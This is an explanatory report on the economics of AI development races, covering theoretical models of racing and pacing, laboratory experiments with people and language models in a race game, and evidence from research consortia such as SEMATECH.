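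Safety training lowers an agency's cost per customer, so it can expand and take sales from its competitors. Each agency therefore invests more in safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit, as in Spencer and Brander's model. Under Tsoy's formulas, the difference can be large. Suppose five agencies offer very similar services (0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. If the agencies do some of the safety training themselves, each ends up with about 1.9 times as much as would maximise their combined profit, and about 9% more than would be best for firms and consumers together. With two agencies, each ends up with 1.3 times as much as would maximise their combined profit, but about 6% less than would be best for firms and consumers together.

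Tsoy finds that competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they chose their spending jointly, but not that adding competitors always increases safety. In this example, each of five agencies would do about 20% less safety training than each of two, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

The provider may invest too little in safety because its safety training helps every agency, while the provider bargains with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit. Together, the agencies might be willing to pay for more, but no single negotiation produces that payment. In the model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to stop using AI. A subsidy for the provider's safety work could help without reducing profits, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

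Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model cannot show whether racing developers spend enough on preventing them. It does apply to agreements about ordinary safety work. In the model, if the five agencies set their safety budgets jointly to maximise industry profit, they would cut safety training by nearly half.

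## Models of when rivals slow down together

In most race models, each developer chooses how careful to be only once and cannot react to its rivals. Real developers can slow down, see whether a rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that can react this way and care only about profit would, without a government forcing them, advance their capabilities only as fast as safety advances, which they call pacing.

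### Racing and pacing

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Nothing can go wrong while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger either stays constant or grows as the firm gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns:

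profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance only as fast as the threshold does. If they are already somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

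A strategy is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from it while the other keeps to it. Which strategies are equilibria depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen above the threshold. If the hazard is the same at every distance above it, the cutoffs are:

racing only: hazard below (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

pacing only: hazard above (1 − *g*) × α

Between the two cutoffs, both strategies are equilibria. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

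Suppose α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2, *r* is 0.3 and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The cutoffs are then 10% and 20% a year. The table shows what each firm earns, in years of current profit, when both start at the threshold. These numbers are invented, but the formulas come from Fudenberg and Koh.

| Hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing only |
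| 15% a year | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% a year | 2.9 | 5.0 | Pacing only |

Each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both slow down, so racing is worth more to both when the hazard is below 10%. A leader that expects its rival to race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because the growth from its own capability falls from 40% to 20% and the rival does not slow down in return. The leader therefore slows down only if the hazard is above 20%.

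Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make this happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less if it slows down until the rival catches up. A small payment might therefore persuade the leader to slow down, but only temporarily, because the rival keeps racing.

Starting late also affects whether firms pause. With a hazard of 15%, tied firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they race forever, because waiting sacrifices too much growth and the danger continues while they wait.

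Firms could also threaten to race forever if either one speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh find that this threat can sustain permanent pacing only if both firms earn more from pacing than from racing. In the example, the threat cannot make firms pace at hazards below 10%. They also find that some firms can earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety than by pacing, so an agreement that suits both firms is not necessarily safe.

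The firms in this model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of hazard.

### What faster safety progress changes

When safety advances faster, firms give up less growth by pacing. In the example, raising safety's speed from half to three quarters of racing speed lowers the first cutoff from 10% to 5% and the second from 20% to 10%. At a hazard of 7%, where racing was the only equilibrium, pacing becomes one too. At 15%, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

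With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall towards zero as the speed of safety progress approaches the speed of racing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the firms' distance above the threshold, racing may remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. The next table shows this for the same example, with cutoffs that measure the rise in annual hazard for each year's worth of racing that the leader is ahead of safety.

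| Speed of safety, as a share of racing speed | Racing only below | Pacing only above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 points | 17.0 points |
| 90% | 2.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Approaching 100% | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

When safety progresses quickly, racing firms stay close to the threshold for a long time, so the danger they face builds up slowly and a firm that holds back avoids little of it. If the hazard rises by 3 points, racing therefore remains an equilibrium at every rate of safety progress in the table, although pacing also becomes an equilibrium when progress is fast enough.

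In this model, neither firm pays for safety progress or can speed it up, so any conclusion about pooled safety research is an inference. If pooling makes the threshold rise faster, it should make pacing easier. But the threshold applies to both firms, and research pooled by domestic developers makes a foreign rival's systems safer only if the rival can use the results. This benefit therefore depends on leakage abroad, which reduced the home country's profit in the trade models.

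Some safety research may not raise the threshold but may make a disaster less likely when systems exceed it. In the model, such research lowers the hazard, which favours racing. Suppose it cuts the hazard from 15% to 5% a year. Firms that were pacing safely would then race, with a 39% probability of disaster within ten years. If they were already racing, the same research would cut their ten-year risk from 78% to 39%. The switch to racing resembles the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found.

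Even a single safety advance could matter if it came at the right time. At a hazard of 15%, tied firms that are 0.6 years of racing above the threshold will race forever. If an advance cut this distance to 0.4 years, they would pause for about ten months and then pace.

### Hidden capabilities

Developers know more about the systems their rivals have released than about those they are still testing. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead after the rival responds. In their example, each year of lag is worth half a year of racing.

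At a hazard of 11%, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about six months. At 15%, the limit is about three years. Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag is, and below 10%, transparency does not help. So transparency matters only when the danger is great enough that both firms want to pace but small enough that each would still race if the other did.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research. Rivals would then respond sooner to a firm that broke an agreement to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about a rival's capability could make disaster more likely. The results differ because Armstrong's teams use the information to choose how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to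 respond to a rival that speeds up.

The evaluator's findings have to reach the competitor whose restraint matters. If two American developers reveal their progress only to each other, they shorten the lag between themselves but not the lag between them and a Chinese rival. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, each country would need to learn about the other's unreleased systems, though not necessarily how to build them.

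The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its release. That assumption is doubtful for AI systems that developers already use in their own research, and it makes hidden progress look less dangerous than it may be.

### When developers cannot respond to each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Rivals cannot punish a developer for speeding up, so a voluntary promise to slow down does not hold.

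Gan measures the incentive to hurry by a "hurdle", the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over time, so 1% a month for a year makes 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The hurdle for a racing developer is:

hurdle = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is now the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main scenario, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25% and π is one half. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

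| Reason to hurry | Contribution to the hurdle, per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality: each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds | 0.50% |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves the odds of the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | about 8.3% |

When a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, only the discounting part of the hurdle remains. The hurdle under racing is 33 times as high as the hurdle under the common rule.

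Gan calculated the size of the contest part by assuming that racing developers put half their computing into capability research, then working out how strong the contest would have to be to explain this. If developers hurry partly because they underestimate the danger, the contest part includes that effect too. The hurdle is also much lower, at 1.7% a month, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that probability is below about 12%, no contest in the model is strong enough to explain the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the probability should be higher at full speed.

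If only one of the three developers adopts the research share that a common rule would set, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Gan also shows how developers might respond to better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. If pooling has a similar effect, it would still make everyone safer, but by less than the developers' test results might suggest.

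Developers in Gan's model respond differently to safety research than firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where faster safety progress makes pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a completely safe speed, which rises as safety advances. Gan's developers face some danger at any speed, and better safety research can leave them with less danger to avoid by waiting.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. If the audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the developers would offset part of the benefit by expanding capability research. A common rule would lower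 the probability to about 6% if safety research stayed at 5% of computing, and to 4% if it rose to 25%.

Gan's conclusion about the accord follows partly from the model's assumption that developers cannot respond to each other, which means they have no use for information about their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could help to sustain pacing if they revealed a developer's internal progress to its rivals. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

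### Waiting for a rival to go first

Developers may also wait because they hope to learn from someone else's accident. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. An early release shows whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Testing finds only some unsafe systems. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later. The two systems may share faults because developers build them in similar ways.

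This can lead to premature release. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, testing is perfect, and the first firm keeps 80% of the market. Serving the whole market with a safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe system costs its owner 5. If both firms release early, they split the market, and each earns or loses half as much in the first period. Under Choi and colleagues' rules, a firm expects:

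| What the firm does | Unrelated faults | Identical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| It releases early, rival waits | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Both release early | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| It waits, rival releases early | 0.29 | 0.16 |

If the faults are unrelated, a firm waits when it expects its rival to wait, and releases early only if it fears being left behind. If the faults are identical, it releases early whatever it expects its rival to do. When one system is safe, the other is too, so a firm that goes first is more likely to face a successful competitor later and gains more from its early start. Choi and colleagues find that, in general, more closely related faults make a race more likely. Pooled safety research could therefore do some harm if it led developers to build systems with the same weaknesses, though it could also remove those weaknesses.

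When testing is poor, rivals can have the opposite problem, with each waiting for the other to release first. Suppose testing reveals nothing, both systems have the same 30% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe one costs 4, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases first while the other waits expects to lose 0.08, while the one that waits expects to gain 0.28. Neither firm releases, although their combined expected gain would be 0.20 if one did.

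Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but they judge it by the firms' joint profit. If an accident would greatly harm others, the delay may be good for the public. Their model also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. A country could gain by letting a foreign rival go first if any accident stayed abroad and the country could learn from it, but not if the accident were a disaster for both countries.

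### Is the race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and races only because it fears the other will race. Governments would need to enforce an agreement to escape a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma they may only need to convince each other that they will pause.

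In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that two states seeking superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, could end up either pausing or racing. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the harm from losing control, the winner's advantage, the gap between the two states, and their uncertainty about what superintelligence requires.

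A simplified version shows why these models differ from the usual view. Suppose two equal states compete for a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races wins unless there is a disaster. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

| What the state does | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
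| It races, rival pauses | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| It pauses, rival races | −0.150 | −0.750 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. The game switches from the first to the second when the harm from a disaster is about 2.3 times the value of winning. If the loser kept 30% of the winner's benefit, the switch would happen at about 1.3 times. In Roussel and colleagues' full model too, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a moratorium easier to sustain.

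They find two other possibilities when one state is ahead. If losing control would do very great harm, both states may pause whatever the other does. If it would do less harm, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can safely let a laggard catch up because only the most capable system is dangerous, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard can cause a disaster by cutting corners.

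In 2025, the American research institute RAND published a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that has a similar result for two equal players. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Roussel and colleagues write that the model also includes what states gain along the way and when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

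Tan argues that the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter states once the race has begun. Suppose the prize is worth 10, deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 100. A state expects a payoff of −2 if it deploys first and −10 if its rival does, so it deploys even though it expects a loss. If the disaster is twice as harmful, the expected payoffs fall to −12 and −20, and deploying first is still better by 8. Tan calls the range of prize values for which this happens the "suicide region", which widens as disasters become more harmful.

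The table shows the same effect. When the rival races, a state does better by 0.425 if it races too, whichever cost applies. Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy and that waiting does not change the danger. The RAND model starts earlier, when each side can still choose whether to race. So the two models differ mainly in whether a state can still influence its rival.

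If waiting does reduce the danger, Tan's result can reverse. Suppose the rival feels less hurried when the home state holds back, and this lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 1%. Waiting is then worth −1, compared with −2 for deploying first. If the loss from a disaster were 200, waiting would be worth −2 and deploying first −12, so a worse disaster would strengthen the case for waiting.

A state may also rush because it thinks it is more careful than its rival. In Tan's model, if a state believes its own system is 5 percentage points less likely to cause a disaster with a loss of 100, deploying first is worth an extra 5 to it. Sharing safety research with the rival could remove this incentive by making the two systems equally safe. This is again an inference, because neither state can share research in the model.

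But in the simplified moratorium example, safer technology could make it harder for states to agree to pause. If safety research cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5%, a state facing a disaster cost of 5 would expect 0.70 from racing against a rival that pauses, compared with 0.50 if both paused, so the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. If both states were going to race anyway, the same research would make both better off.

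The evidence about which column fits today's governments is weak. Roussel and colleagues cite public statements by AI researchers and polls showing growing concern, including one in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence delayed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These suggest that many people take the risk seriously, but they don't show how the American or Chinese government would weigh a disaster against losing the race.

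Checking on a rival's progress might help less near the end of a race than at the start. Tan expects a state to take more care if it can confirm that its rival is years from deployment. But a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. The race in Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so transparency does not cause such a rush. Tan proposes combining verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for states to wait as long as is best for both.

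## Laboratory experiments on races and research cooperation

Several race models depend on how a developer responds when its rival speeds up or pulls ahead. Experiments can show how people respond in that position, though only with small sums at stake. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them to run companies that raced each other. Of those recruited, 340 finished.

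### The race game

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and see what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies get 50 each.

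The winner, or each tied player, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race:

probability of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback. The table shows a player's expected points under these rules if the race lasts nine rounds.

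| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always chooses Unsafe, rival never does | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player never chooses Unsafe, rival always does | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players earn much more if both stay safe than if both race. But one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who makes none, and it adds little risk. When the maximum risk is 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because the players earn slightly more if both race.

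### What people did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting data, that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60% and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced.

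They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the 10% group and the others is not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. Suppose a player has just chosen Safe in an even race and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next. By their main estimate, this chance rises to about 65% if the rival has just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the effect falls just short of statistical significance. So part of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

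The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, as the title claims, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were somewhat less likely to choose it again. Players' earlier choices also determined who was behind, so the effect of being behind cannot be separated from the effect of those choices.

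The rules also give players who are behind a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. A player who expects to lose has no setback to fear and earns an extra 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe. In a real race, however, a losing developer could still cause an accident.

Being behind had a different effect in a patent-race experiment, where players chose how much to invest in research. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assigned some players to start ahead and others behind. Players put in the most effort when tied and the least when behind. Trying harder costs money in a patent race, whereas the faster choice in the AI race game pays more right away. Whether a lagging developer gives up or cuts corners may therefore depend on whether it can speed up cheaply.

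In the game, a player can lose the prize because of a rival's unsafe choices, but a rival's setback does the player no harm. Players therefore have no reason to slow down so that a rival will be more careful, or to help a rival become safer, and the experiment cannot show whether people would cooperate to prevent a disaster that hurts them both. Fernández Domingos and Han list this focus on private risk among the study's limitations.

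### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested language models playing the game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

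The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round. The last row comes from a model in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
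| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and the two GPT models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Neither people nor the five models in the table showed anything close to the sharp drop that the theory predicts between 60% and 90%.

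People also differed more from one another than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the people, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it responded much less to what its opponent had just done.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. The share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the least cautious description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

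It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. The test did not include the models in the table, which might have done better.

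Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of decisions with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. These figures do not show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed too. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 points a round in a five-company race.

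In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was behind and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when behind and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues point out that a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead, so the reversal does not necessarily mean that leading makes the model reckless.

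These experiments don't show how AI companies or states would act. The models were following a short description of a game and had nothing to lose. A company's choices depend on its investors, managers, staff and legal duties, and a government has to consider voters or a ruling party. If changing one sentence about an imaginary executive can make a cautious model play recklessly, the results reflect the prompt more than the institution the model is supposed to represent. The human volunteers are a better guide to how people react to a rival, but they made quick decisions alone, for a £2 prize.

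### Research contracts between competitors

Economists have also used experiments to test whether competitors do more research when they can agree on how much to do. Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, had 114 students in the Netherlands run firms in 57 two-firm markets. The firms sold similar products and competed on price. They set prices every round and chose how much to spend on cost-reducing research every five rounds. In some markets but not others, the two firms could sign a binding contract to do the same amount of research.

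The spillover was either zero or complete. Theory predicts that contracts will reduce research with no spillover and increase it with complete spillover. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for firms without contracts. The second is either the prediction for firms that sign a contract or the average observed when firms could sign one, whether or not they did.

| Spillover | Predicted research | Observed research | Observed price |
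|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 → 9.5 | 19.9 → 20.1 | 94.3 → 103.2 |
| Complete | 4.8 → 10.0 | 10.6 → 17.4 | 93.5 → 93.5 |

With complete spillovers, the option of a contract raised research by 64%, as the theory predicts, although firms did more research than predicted in both cases. Suetens's *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*, an earlier experiment where firms competed on quantity, found that communication also brought research to the cooperative level, but only when spillovers were complete.

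Without spillovers, average research did not fall as predicted, partly because firms signed fewer contracts. The firms that did sign agreed on less research than they would have been expected to do separately at the prices they were charging. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that cooperation raises research when spillovers are high more strongly than the prediction that it lowers research when they are low.

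Buyers did not benefit from the extra research. With complete spillovers, it lowered the average cost of making a unit from about 29 to 15, but the average price stayed at 93.5. If the firms had competed on price as the theory assumes, buyers would have received some of the saving.

Suetens measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit. With complete spillovers, firms that could not sign contracts averaged 0.20. Firms that could sign contracts averaged 0.41 in rounds covered by a contract and −0.03 in other rounds. Without spillovers, the corresponding figures were 0.21, 0.49 and 0.12. The firms could not discuss prices, and their research contracts contained no terms about them.

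The evidence that the contracts caused the collusion is weaker, because firms chose whether to sign. Pairs that trusted each other may have been more likely both to sign and to keep prices high. Suetens partly addresses this by looking at 20 pairs that had a contract in some rounds but not in others, and finds more collusion in the rounds with a contract. The same pattern appeared in a further test where players changed partners every five rounds, though that test had only five independent groups.

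Suetens thinks real firms might collude more than the students did, because their managers can meet. But she also cites earlier experiments in which collusion was more common when there were few sellers. The United States has several leading AI developers, so the effect might be weaker there than in a market with two firms. Even so, the experiment gives competition authorities a reason to watch prices when developers agree on research budgets. Its findings apply less to developers that only share safety test results, because the contracts in the experiment fixed spending.

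### Subsidies for cooperation

In *Public subsidies and cooperation in research and development*, Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues (2022) tested whether paying competitors to cooperate leads to more research. Players in two-firm markets first said whether they wanted to do joint research, then chose how much to invest in developing a new product. Cooperating firms shared the cost, and both could sell the product if the research succeeded.

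Without subsidies, players were about 10 percentage points more willing to cooperate when spillovers were high, and about 20 points less willing when competition was stronger. In markets where theory predicted that a subsidy would change the players' decision, it raised their willingness to cooperate by 36 points. But the average rate of investment fell by up to 6 points. Lower spending does not necessarily mean less innovation, because partners avoid paying for the same work twice. Still, because investment can fall when cooperation rises, a government cannot judge such a subsidy by how many firms agree to cooperate.

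### No test with a foreign rival

None of these experiments lets two domestic players cooperate against a foreign one, and no other published experiment seems to either. The two studies of research contracts and subsidies used markets with only two firms. Pham and colleagues' larger races had up to five companies, but they could not pool research or form alliances.

Laboratory experiments have therefore not tested the predictions that a foreign rival gains when domestic firms agree to do less research and loses when those firms learn much more from each other than it learns from them. Researchers could test both by adding a third seller to Suetens's market that receives a fixed share of the other firms' research but cannot sign a contract with them. To include a shared hazard, they could add a disaster that any of the three firms might cause and that would wipe out the earnings of all three.

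## Evidence from earlier industries

Firms in earlier industries had foreign rivals, which the laboratory experiments lacked. But researchers have mostly measured how cooperation affected the firms that took part rather than their competitors abroad. The best-studied cases are research consortia, in which competing firms pay for joint research, and agreements between nuclear operators to prevent accidents.

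### How much research reaches competitors

Griliches put typical spillovers at 0.2 to 0.4, below the two-firm threshold of one half, so joint budgeting would reduce research. With two home firms and a foreign rival, joint budgeting would still reduce research at a domestic spillover of 0.2 or 0.3. At 0.4, it would increase research only if less than 0.2 leaked abroad.

Estimates by the economist Wolfgang Keller suggest that research benefits industries at home more than industries abroad. *Trade and the Transmission of Technology* (2002) attributed about half of the effect of research on an industry's productivity to the industry's own research, 30% to other industries in the same country and 20% to industries abroad. In *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion* (2002), Keller found that the benefit of another country's research halved with roughly every 1,200 kilometres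 of distance, though distance mattered less in later years. Keller's data are for manufacturing between 1970 and 1995. The same rate can't apply to AI papers that anyone can download, because it would mean that less than 1% of the benefit of research in San Francisco reaches Beijing.

Computer chips may be a closer comparison. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *Sematech* that most knowledge about producing chips stays inside the firm, but a significant fraction reaches other firms. In their 1994 study of memory chips, they found that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. It learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones.

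If research spilled over as production experience does, the domestic spillover and the leakage abroad would each be about one third. In the three-firm model, joint budgeting would then reduce home research and help the foreign rival. Pooling results would leave the rival's profit roughly unchanged if a third of the pooled results also reached the rival. But these estimates measure what firms learn from production, and published research may spread more easily than factory experience.

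*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects that the earlier models combine. It found that American firms tend to benefit from research by firms with similar technology and to lose from research by firms that sell to the same customers. The benefits were larger overall, so research was worth much more to the economy than to the firms that paid for it. A 2019 update by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen put the total return at about four times the private return and found no decline since the 1980s.

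That ratio doesn't give a value for β, because the extra benefit is spread over many firms and each competitor may receive only a small part of it. None of these estimates covers AI developers, and a spillover measured for research that cuts costs may be wrong for safety research. Still, they suggest that a government should not assume spillovers are high enough for joint budgeting to increase research.

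### SEMATECH

In the early 1980s, Japanese chip makers rapidly took market share from American ones. Fourteen American firms responded in 1987 by forming SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing technology. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how it worked. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Department of Defense contributed just under half of an annual budget of about $200 million. The consortium could not sell chips, and members remained free to do their own research.

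Only American-owned firms could join the SEMATECH consortium. In 1988 it turned away the American subsidiary of a Japanese company. Irwin and Klenow say the company was Hitachi, but Flamm and Wang say in *SEMATECH Revisited* that it was NEC.

The consortium also tried to limit leakage. Companies that developed manufacturing equipment with its help could not sell that equipment to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members could still get new equipment six to nine months early, but they could form joint ventures with foreign partners, and equipment makers could sell to foreign chip firms. As SEMATECH shifted its budget towards equipment makers, whose funding rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, their sales to foreign firms probably became a more important source of leakage.

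Irwin and Klenow examined whether members of the SEMATECH consortium did more research or less. Spending should rise if the consortium got members to pay for research that would help the whole industry, which firms acting alone tend to neglect, and fall if it saved them from each doing the same work. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American firms, six of them SEMATECH members, between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes from year to year, each firm's age and its research spending the year before.

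Average research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales among firms that joined SEMATECH, and from 7.4% to 11.3% among those that never did. After adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year. Since the consortium's budget was about $200 million, each dollar it spent would have replaced at least $1.50 of members' own research. They interpreted this as a gain in efficiency, because members could get the same knowledge for less money. Of the five members that answered their questions, two said SEMATECH had allowed them to spend less on research and three said it had made no difference.

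Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and that 12 of the 71 firms did not produce chips or similar devices. The table shows their estimates of the effect of membership, in percentage points of sales. The estimates in the second column give more weight to firms with more assets.

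| Firms compared | All firms count equally | Larger firms count more |
|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Broad-range chip makers only | −0.21 | −1.29 |
| Broad-range and specialised chip makers | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| The same, plus firms that only design chips | +0.07 | −1.21 |

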